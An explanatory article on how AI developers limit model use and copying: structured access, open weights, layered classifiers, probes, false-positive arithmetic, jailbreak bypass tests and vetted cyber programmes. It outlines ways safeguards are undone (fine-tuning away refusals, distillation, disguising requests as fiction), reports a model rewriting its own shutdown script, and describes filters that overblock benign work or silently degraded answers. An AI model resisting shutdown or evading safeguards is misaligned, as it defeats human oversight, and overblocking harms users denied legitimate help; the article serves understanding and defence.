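# Limiting how deployed AI models are used, and limiting how they are changed or copied

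## What separates limits on use from limits on changing or copying a model?

AI developers place two kinds of limits on the people who use their models. Use controls govern what people do with a model, including who may use it, for what purposes, how much and in what way. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent and a cap on the requests a customer may send in an hour. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the model without permission, copying it, or building an equivalent from what they learn about it. The clearest example is keeping the model's file on guarded servers.

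Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, drew this distinction in *Structured access* (2022), a paper about letting people benefit from powerful models without handing the models over. The distinction matters mainly because limits on use depend on limits on modification. A limit on use does little for a developer if users can remove it by changing the model.

### Weights, and how people reach them

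A language model consists of a small amount of code and a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. To run the model on a text, a computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and can also change its weights.

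Most people use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, and never handle the file of weights. They reach these models through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and get answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", which is a little loose because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

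The same paper arranges the options on a scale from closed to open. Google's Flamingo is at the closed end, since outsiders could not use it at all. Midjourney let people use its model through its own application, Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API, and OpenAI let customers both use GPT-5 and adapt it to their needs. People could download Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. BigScience made BLOOM available to download along with its training code and data, under a licence that restricts use.

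Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might use it to teach a model the house style, but it might also be used to teach a model to stop refusing requests. Anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights, while users of a hosted model can do so only if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. It requires access to the other model's answers but not its weights.

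### Why limits on use need protecting

Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for deployment that lets people use a model through a controlled interface without receiving the model itself. The developer keeps control by "technical and sometimes bureaucratic methods", and the controls on use fall roughly into those two groups.

Software-level use controls are built into the model, as trained refusals are, or into the software around it, as with filters that check a request before it reaches the model. Procedural use controls are part of how the developer grants access, and include vetting, rules, quotas and bans. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper calls these "access-level controls". In practice, the two kinds differ in the information they can use. A filter that reads only the request can't distinguish a toxicologist's question about lethal doses from a poisoner's.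 Vetting can, though a poisoner who lies convincingly may still pass.

Modification controls cover only changes made without permission. A developer can allow many modifications and still want a say in which ones are allowed. The API that OpenAI opened in 2020, for instance, let customers train its models on their own data.

A developer might train a model to refuse requests for malware. That refusal is a pattern in the weights, so a user who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. If the developer used a filter instead, the user could avoid it even more easily, because the filter is a separate program and the model runs without it. Banning the user's account would not stop them, because nobody needs an account to run a model on their own machine.

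Someone can also get round the limits without the original file by building an equivalent model, for instance by distillation, that has the same ability but does not refuse. If they give it away, the limits then fail for everyone who has a copy, including people who could never have built one themselves. Shevlane therefore concludes that a developer must both restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

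OpenAI (2024) described the same dependence from the developer's side in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. OpenAI and Microsoft had found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations and had disrupted them. OpenAI wrote that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the mechanism holds regardless, because a developer has no account to close when someone runs the model independently.

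### A file and a tool

Earlier debate among AI researchers about "publication norms" was mostly about whether to publish information, meaning the paper, the code or the weights. Shevlane added the idea that a model is both information, a file that one person can send to another, and a tool that a person can use without owning or understanding it. *Structured access* compares a model to a keycard, which carries information in the form of a code. The holder wants to open a door and can do so without learning the code.

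Shared information is hard to govern because the sharer cannot take it back and whoever receives it can easily pass it on.

Released weights are hard to recall. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but a determined user can still get a copy if anybody has stored or re-uploaded it. Weights can also spread without the developer's permission. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before releasing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. These two problems make each other worse. Even if a developer carefully vets the first person to receive a file, it doesn't learn who will get later copies.

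A developer who hosts a model instead of giving out copies keeps more control over it. A user can share a password, but the developer may notice and can cancel it. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents this control as an answer to the "Collingridge dilemma", the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. The developer of a hosted model can still withdraw it or narrow its permitted uses once the effects show.

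Offering a model only as a hosted service does not fully prevent copying, because users keep the answers they receive and can train a distilled copy on enough of them. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) makes the more general point that the ways of reaching a model are not neatly separate, because users may be able to extract information about one component through another. A download gives users the whole model at once, while a hosted service reveals some of it gradually, at a rate that depends on what the provider lets people ask and see.

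### GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-3

Shevlane's historical examples all come from a period of about 18 months and show developers moving from controlling information to controlling a tool.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes. It published only the smallest, with 124 million weights, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse. It released the next size in May, another in August, and the full model of about 1.5 billion weights nine months after the first. OpenAI was controlling information in the simplest way, by deciding which file to publish and when. After it released a file, it had no further control over it.

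The delay did allow time for study. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that they had monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but little evidence that anyone was carrying it out. They added that this monitoring could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals. But in the meantime, students elsewhere were rebuilding GPT-2. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish the result, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was by then no longer workable, since motivated people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI withheld.

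This limits Shevlane's argument, or at least what a single developer can gain from it. Reproduction controls can protect a developer's own model and what the developer discloses about it, but they do nothing to stop a competent outsider who starts from the general state of the field. This matters because, at the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If others will soon publish models with the same abilities, a developer that guards its own model well mostly delays the spread of those abilities.

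Before OpenAI published the larger GPT-2 models, it worked with four research institutions that wanted to study them. Some partners received the model itself under a legal agreement. OpenAI also offered a "secure sampling interface", which let a partner generate text from the model without holding a copy. The interface was a very small-scale example of structured access, three years before the paper that named the approach.

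In November 2019, Microsoft published the weights and training code for DialoGPT, a conversational model built on GPT-2 and trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. It left out the decoder, the code that turns the model's word probabilities into sentences. A footnote in *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the reason as "occasional toxic outputs". People who wanted to talk to the model could ask for an invitation to a hosted demonstration with toxicity controls.

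The lack of an official decoder hardly slowed anyone down. By 6 January 2020 the project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), listed decoders by outsiders alongside its explanation of why Microsoft could not provide one. It mentions a ten-line version from the company Hugging Face. Microsoft wanted researchers to examine the model's offensive output, and may never have expected the missing decoder to keep anybody out. Still, the case shows that withholding a part works only if that part is hard to replace. A programmer could write the decoder in an afternoon, so withholding it did little once Microsoft had released the part that was expensive to make.

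When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights to itself and let customers use the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most smaller firms to run, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source release "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended the product was, who its end users were and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI said it would cut off applications that caused harm, such as spam or harassment. Its rules also excluded targeted political advertising, an example Shevlane highlights.

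Money comes first on that list, so GPT-3's release is hard to read as a safety measure alone. Keeping a model on a company's server prevents others from altering it, but it also keeps the model from competitors and lets the company decide what others may build. Shevlane responds to the objection that structured access centralises power. Neither the commercial motive nor this objection changes how the controls work.

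Years later, OpenAI could still shut down the original GPT-3 models, but it had no comparable way to shut down copies of GPT-2 that others had downloaded. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, a list of retired services, records that the GPT-3 models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) were shut down on 4 January 2024, along with the versions that customers had fine-tuned from them through the old service.

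### One rule, applied twice

Suppose a developer does not want its model to give medical diagnoses, an example Shevlane uses. The details that follow are illustrative.

If the model is hosted, the developer can enforce a ban on diagnosis at several points. It can forbid diagnosis in its terms and turn down a start-up that applies for access to build a symptom checker. It can train the model to answer a description of a rash and a fever with advice to see a doctor. A classifier, a smaller AI system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked, can catch some of what the training missed. If the logs show an account sending thousands of lists of symptoms, the developer can close the account.

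People will get round this rule. A user can write the rash and the fever into a scene from a hospital drama, and the start-up can apply again, saying it is writing quizzes for medical students. But the developer can still repair the rule. Once it notices the hospital dramas, it can adjust the filter for every user at once. To escape the rule permanently, someone would have to steal the weights, distil a copy from the model's answers, or slip the wrong training examples into a fine-tuning service.

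If the developer publishes the weights, the rule becomes a clause in the licence, a refusal trained into the model, and perhaps a filter that comes as a separate download. The start-up can then skip the filter, fine-tune the model on pairs of symptoms and diagnoses until it stops refusing, and post the result for others to use. None of these steps requires the developer's cooperation "or even its knowledge", as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says of what becomes possible after a download. The licence still applies, and a company with assets and a reputation may well respect it, but others may not. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for military purposes their licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are released.

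The rule still works on the many users of a downloaded model who lack the skill or a reason to remove it, but not on the people who most want to break it.

| | Hosted model | Model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Use controls** | Trained refusals; filters on requests and answers; vetting, quotas, monitoring, bans | Trained refusals; a filter supplied with the model; licence terms; vetting before the download |
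| **What undoes them** | Rewording that slips past the filter; customers who lie about their purpose | Fine-tuning; running the model without the filter; ignoring the licence |
| **Modification and reproduction controls** | Weights stay on the provider's servers; checks on fine-tuning; limits on collecting answers in bulk | Licence terms; training meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder |
| **What undoes them** | Theft or leak of the weights; distillation; harmful examples that pass the checks | Copying the file; enough further training |

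Some arrangements fall in between. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists gated access, in which only approved people, such as researchers, may have the weights. Vetting recipients is a procedural use control that the developer can apply only once, before handing over the weights. After that, the control depends on the recipients' honesty and on how well they guard the weights.

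A developer who intends to publish a model's weights has to consider what the model could do if someone removed its limits. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, for biological and chemical work and for hacking, and found that it still did not reach the level of ability that the company classes as "High".

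The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since written the distinction into company policy. It offers models both as a hosted service and as open weights, and on 3 December 2026 it published rules that require a separate approval for each, so approval for hosting does not automatically allow download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) also reports a Concordia AI evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. The unfiltered condition matches the situation of someone who downloads the weights and adds no filter of their own, though this is a single evaluation of a single behaviour.

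The rows of the table overlap because Shevlane's categories sort controls by purpose, and the same tool can serve both purposes. *Structured access* lists quotas under each. A cap of 1,000 requests a day limits how much spam one customer can produce and slows down anyone collecting answers to train a copy. Vetting can likewise turn away both fraudsters and competitors who want the model's answers as training data. However, the right setting may differ between the two purposes. A daily cap low enough to make spamming unprofitable could still let someone with a few hundred accounts collect enough answers over time to train a copy.

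## How does a hosted model block a request?

Suppose a programmer pastes code into a chatbot and asks it to find the security holes. The code may be the programmer's own, or it may run on a server the programmer wants to break into. A large provider checks a request like this at several points, and only one of the checks, the trained refusal, is part of the model.

| Layer | What it works from | What it can do | When someone runs the weights themselves |
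|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Identity, payment details, earlier flags, remaining quota | Admit the request or turn it away; make later layers stricter | Gone |
| Input classifier | The request and the conversation so far | Let the request through, block it, or pass it to a weaker model | Gone, unless the user adds one |
| Trained refusals | The whole conversation | Answer, answer in part, or decline | Present until someone fine-tunes them away |
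| Output classifier | The answer as the model writes it, often alongside the request | Stop the answer partway, or pass the request to a weaker model | Gone, unless the user adds one |
| Logging and later review | Many conversations over days or weeks | Flag or close the account; supply examples for better filters | Gone |

### From the account to the answer

The account check can determine how strictly the later layers treat the request, even though it gives the provider no information about the code. Two people can therefore send the same words and get different answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, describes refusing a wider range of hacking-related requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. OpenAI trained this adjustable boundary into the model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

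Next, a classifier checks the request. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this in two stages, a fast one for all traffic and a slower one for traffic that looks suspicious. OpenAI's fast stage looks for a topic, such as biology or hacking. A second model, which the security company NeuralTrust describes as a trained "safety reasoner", then checks whether the content breaks OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of misuse. A topic filter would flag the programmer's question because it is plainly about security, and the second stage would then have to determine whether it breaks the policy.

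If the request gets through, the model may still decline. A model trained to refuse can consider the whole conversation, so it can respond to a pattern that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that reviewers at the company saw this when they tested Mythos 5, then the company's most capable model. It refused requests late in a conversation because of the combined content of its earlier answers.

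Developers also test this layer separately. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of hacking prompts worded to get round refusals, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. For a similar set of tests, OpenAI notes that the attackers wrote their prompts to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores.

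The output classifier runs while the model is writing. It can catch a harmful answer to a request that seemed innocent and stop the answer before the user receives all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that intervene during generation, and NeuralTrust adds that the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether to resume.

Some misuse only shows up across many conversations, so providers also keep records. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring all traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company says it logs every time a person looks at the data and does not train models on it. The loss of privacy is still real, and it affects customers with confidential material even if they never trigger a filter.

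A weaker model may answer a blocked request instead of the user getting a refusal. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model answers and the user gets a notice. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API receives a refusal with a category by default, but its developer can opt in to the same fallback. OpenAI leaves switching models to the user, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable one.

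For a short time, one of Fable 5's safeguards made answers worse without telling users. It applied to requests for help with building rival frontier models. Users who don't know about a block cannot appeal against it or tell whether a safeguard caused a bad answer. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objected to the lack of notice. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had replaced the measure with a visible fallback.

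*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern models at the point of use, notes that controls on the platform around a hosted model can survive fine-tuning. So a customer who fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service may weaken its refusals but still face the classifiers and the account check.

### How a filter can be cheap enough to run on everything

Using one language model to check every word that another one reads and writes is expensive. A cheaper method uses work that the main model has already done. As a model processes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, its activations. A probe is a tiny classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

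p = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The result, *p*, is the estimated probability that the conversation is harmful.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that such a probe on a mid-sized model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model acting as a separate classifier uses about 8 billion.

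Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first averaged its scores over 16 tokens, because one odd word can briefly raise the score. The second gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Each training conversation had a single label, harmful or harmless, but harmful conversations often open innocently, and a plain training rule would push the probe to score those openings as harmful. With the new weighting, the probe could rate the opening as harmless and the later text as harmful.

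Probes also make different mistakes from separate classifiers, even when both are trained on the same kind of data. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange, and a language model trained as a classifier checks the suspicious ones. The final score for those exchanges combines the two models' scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

Google has tried using probes to spot hacking requests to its model Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) confirms the saving but reports that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. This matters because long inputs are normal when a model works through a large body of code. Anthropic weighted the training examples for Fable 5's classifiers towards long tasks in which the model acts on its own, reasoning that these make large-scale abuse possible.

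### Why most blocks fall on harmless requests

A classifier scores each request, and the provider blocks those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are harmful depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are overall.

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 9% of its blocks are correct.

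Now suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. It stops about 10,000 of them, and only about 1% of its blocks are correct. If the provider got there by moving the threshold, the classifier would catch at most one more harmful request, the one it missed before, and would wrongly block about 9,000 more harmless ones. This tradeoff would be absurd for a spam filter, but a provider could reasonably accept it for requests that might help someone make a biological weapon.

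A provider should also be slow to ban someone over a single block, because at 9%, ten out of eleven blocked requests came from people doing nothing wrong. Counting repeated blocks helps less than one might expect, because false alarms are concentrated among some users. A toxicologist or a security tester will trip the same filter week after week, while most users never do.

Checking requests in two stages eases the problem. A false alarm at the first stage uses some of the provider's computing time but doesn't affect the user, so the first threshold can be low. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and that the complete system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the invented service would examine about 55,000 requests more closely and block about 500.

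### Published tests

Anthropic's first public version of this kind of filter dates from January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is named after the "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content that the company uses to generate training examples. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Both increases were low compared with the alternatives the paper tested, but high for a service with millions of users.

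A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Paid testers looked for a single technique that would get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

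| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
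| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The second design differs from the first in that its classifier reads the answer alongside the request, because some answers look harmless alone. The fall in compute is large and easy to measure, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. The last design has the best rate, but that rate is based on one discovery, and a second would have made it slightly worse than the rates for the two designs above it. Nobody in the paid programme found a technique that worked on all eight questions against either two-stage design. Experts outside the programme found one against the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

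OpenAI's reports are less precise. Its filters for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models, and the company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for ways past them. "Potentially harmful" activity includes plenty of ordinary security work, so some of the additional blocks are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the filters cause friction for benign users. It warned that Astra's checks might stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security.

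### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the safety margin

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic built two products with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and a few other areas, including attempts to copy the model through its answers. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

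The classifiers greatly affect what a user can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, which involved turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Because Fable 5's classifiers hand such work to Opus 4.8, Anthropic treats Fable 5 as equal to Opus 4.8 at hacking. On a similar test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 steps. A filter may need to see a good part of a long task before flagging it.

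Outside the blocked areas, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% of requests in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many requests, but Anthropic intended Fable 5's filters to be much broader.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) sorts security requests into benign ones, ambiguous ones such as searching for vulnerabilities, and clearly harmful ones such as building a chain of working attacks. Anthropic's classifiers aim to block the ambiguous and harmful requests. They also block some requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The programmer's request about the pasted code may well fall within it, regardless of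 who owns the server.

The margin lowers the chance that a harmful request scores just under the threshold. An attacker also has to shift a request's score further, because a trick that shifts it only a little will probably unblock something in the margin and leave the dangerous material blocked.

This reasoning was tested within days, when researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code that showed how to exploit one. The model was suspended for more than two weeks as a result. Anthropic then repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the technique got the model to do only things that fell within the margin. Anthropic was judging its own product,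 but other laboratories can repeat the comparison using models on public sale.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well it would block a new technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the first version was too strict.

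Outside testers also ran into the margin. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.

These losses barely affect the usual measure of over-caution, which is how often a model refuses harmless questions. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 through the API with harmless questions on sensitive subjects, it recorded refusals in only 0.01% of cases. A question that Opus 4.8 answers presumably doesn't count as a refusal, so a model with a fallback can have a very low refusal rate even if many people with harmless questions get answers from a weaker model.

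A provider can later reduce how many harmless requests it blocks, as Anthropic did for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because good and bad purposes are so hard to tell apart in that field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

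Anthropic defends launching with such blunt filters by saying that waiting for better ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues from the user's side that nobody was going to offer the public an unfiltered Mythos, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it always. This argument is persuasive for a programmer who rarely meets the filter, but it doesn't help a virologist, who got Opus nearly every time. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, though it reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

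### How well the filters hold, and how bad a bypass is

People sometimes get past these systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking question OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also tested Fable 5 before its launch. Within hours, its staff found a technique that worked on single questions, and about two days later they could sometimes use it for several steps of a longer task. They had not made it work reliably for complete long tasks by the time Fable 5 went on sale. The institute warned against using these times to rank the two companies' safeguards because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

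Other testers had less success. A public contest with prizes drew about 100,000 attempts to get past a similar set of filters on Opus 4.8 and produced two bypasses, each of which worked for one fairly simple task. However, the contestants could not automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and a serious attacker could do both. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back after a block, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 when those two models had their ordinary safeguards.

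Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable. It wants any remaining bypass to take enough time and resources that it can notice and respond before anyone uses the bypass on a large scale. By that standard the filters depend on the logs, because a delay of a few days helps only if someone is monitoring for attacks during that time.

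When a bypass does come to light, developers and governments have had no agreed way to say how serious it is, as the argument over Amazon's finding made plain. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique opens up.
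- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and how few attempts it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. A technique would score high on all four criteria if it gave users access to most of Mythos 5's hacking ability with a single message and anyone could look it up.

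Scores on this scale would change over time. Discoverability rises when someone posts a technique online. Capability gain shrinks as other models catch up, so a bypass rated severe might be minor a year later, even if nobody repairs the filter. The draft also doesn't settle how to combine the four scores, including whether a narrow bypass that gives very dangerous help should rank above a broad one that gives little. Anthropic has said it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a case in the most severe class.

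## How do developers limit who uses a model, and how much?

When someone asks a model to find security holes in code, a filter cannot determine whether that person owns the server the code runs on. The provider can ask that person for identification and a promise to test only their own systems. It can also cap how much each customer uses the model. These procedural controls apply to the customer and the amount of use, so a customer cannot evade them by rewording a request, but might by giving a false name.

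### Accounts, countries and purposes

An ordinary account links a customer's requests to each other, and the payment details link them loosely to a person or company. Some providers ask for more identifying information. When OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations that use its API, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified the organisation but not the individual users. This leaves a large gap because one verified company may have thousands of employees or may put the model inside an app with millions of users.

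Providers also restrict use by place. OpenAI lists supported countries, and Ansari notes that free use depends on being in one of them. Customers can sometimes choose where the computation happens, but this option is mainly for complying with data-protection rules and doesn't limit who may use the model. A location check shows where a request seems to come from, which is weak evidence of the sender's citizenship. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

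Terms of use limit what customers may use a model for. OpenAI lets members of its cybersecurity programme work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to pass their access on to their own customers. OpenAI can check little of this in advance, but the terms give it grounds to close the account of a customer who breaks them. It also makes the answers on the application form part of the contract, so a company that lies on the form risks a legal dispute.

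Developers sort customers into usage tiers mostly by how much they have paid. OpenAI has a free tier and five more, which customers reach after paying $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000, according to Ansari. Starting over after a ban is more expensive because the customer has to build up a payment history again. But $1,000 is not much for a criminal group, and paying it shows only that a customer can pay.

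### Vetted programmes for hacking abilities

Broad filters affect security professionals more than most users, because their work looks like an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both exempted vetted customers from some safeguards, but they chose those customers differently.

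In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which began with the software that most needed protecting. Its partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports nearly 50 partners at the start and 150 more invited later, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

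OpenAI accepts applications, including from individuals, to a programme it first called Trusted Access for Cyber, which has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A company called Persona checks applicants' identities, and OpenAI then decides whether to grant access. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. The requirements in the table come from OpenAI's help pages, including *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and from Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

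| | Project Glasswing, before October 2026 | Daybreak, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | Organisations that Anthropic invited because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic | Adults and organisations doing authorised defensive work; only organisations can apply for Red |
| **What they must show** | That they meet Anthropic's security requirements | Individuals: government ID, signals such as the health of their device, and a login key stored on a physical device. Organisations: proof of the business and a description of the work; for Red, a single company-controlled login for staff |
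| **What they get** | Claude Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on the newest ones too, plus the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| **Permitted purpose** | Defensive cybersecurity | Internal work on systems they own or may test |

Red members need additional approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest hacking model, and by default can reach its API only from approved internet addresses. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of customers.

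OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of what each tier allows. The company wrote a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Red. Blue removes the filters around the model, so nearly all the refusals on this test must have come from the model's own training. OpenAI therefore had to train a different model to give vetted customers these abilities. Blue is more useful for work such as analysing malware or checking that a repair holds.

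The two companies' methods have since converged. In October 2026 Anthropic enlarged its Cyber Verification Program, to which security professionals can apply, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of its three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to customers on paid plans and to those who use the models through linked cloud accounts or other companies' products. Anthropic runs a similar programme for biologists, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists vetted programmes as the only way to get that model. A virologist whose requests the public filters nearly always send to a weaker model can therefore apply to the biology programme.

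### How a rate limit works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits, not the tokens of text that a model processes. The bucket holds at most *b* permits, and each request takes one out. New permits arrive at a rate of *r* a minute and are discarded if the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, a request fails, usually with an error message that includes how long the customer's software should wait.

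The provider needs to store only two numbers for each account, the number of permits left and the time of the last request. When a new request arrives after Δt minutes, the provider's software calculates

permits = min(*b*, old permits + *r* × Δt)

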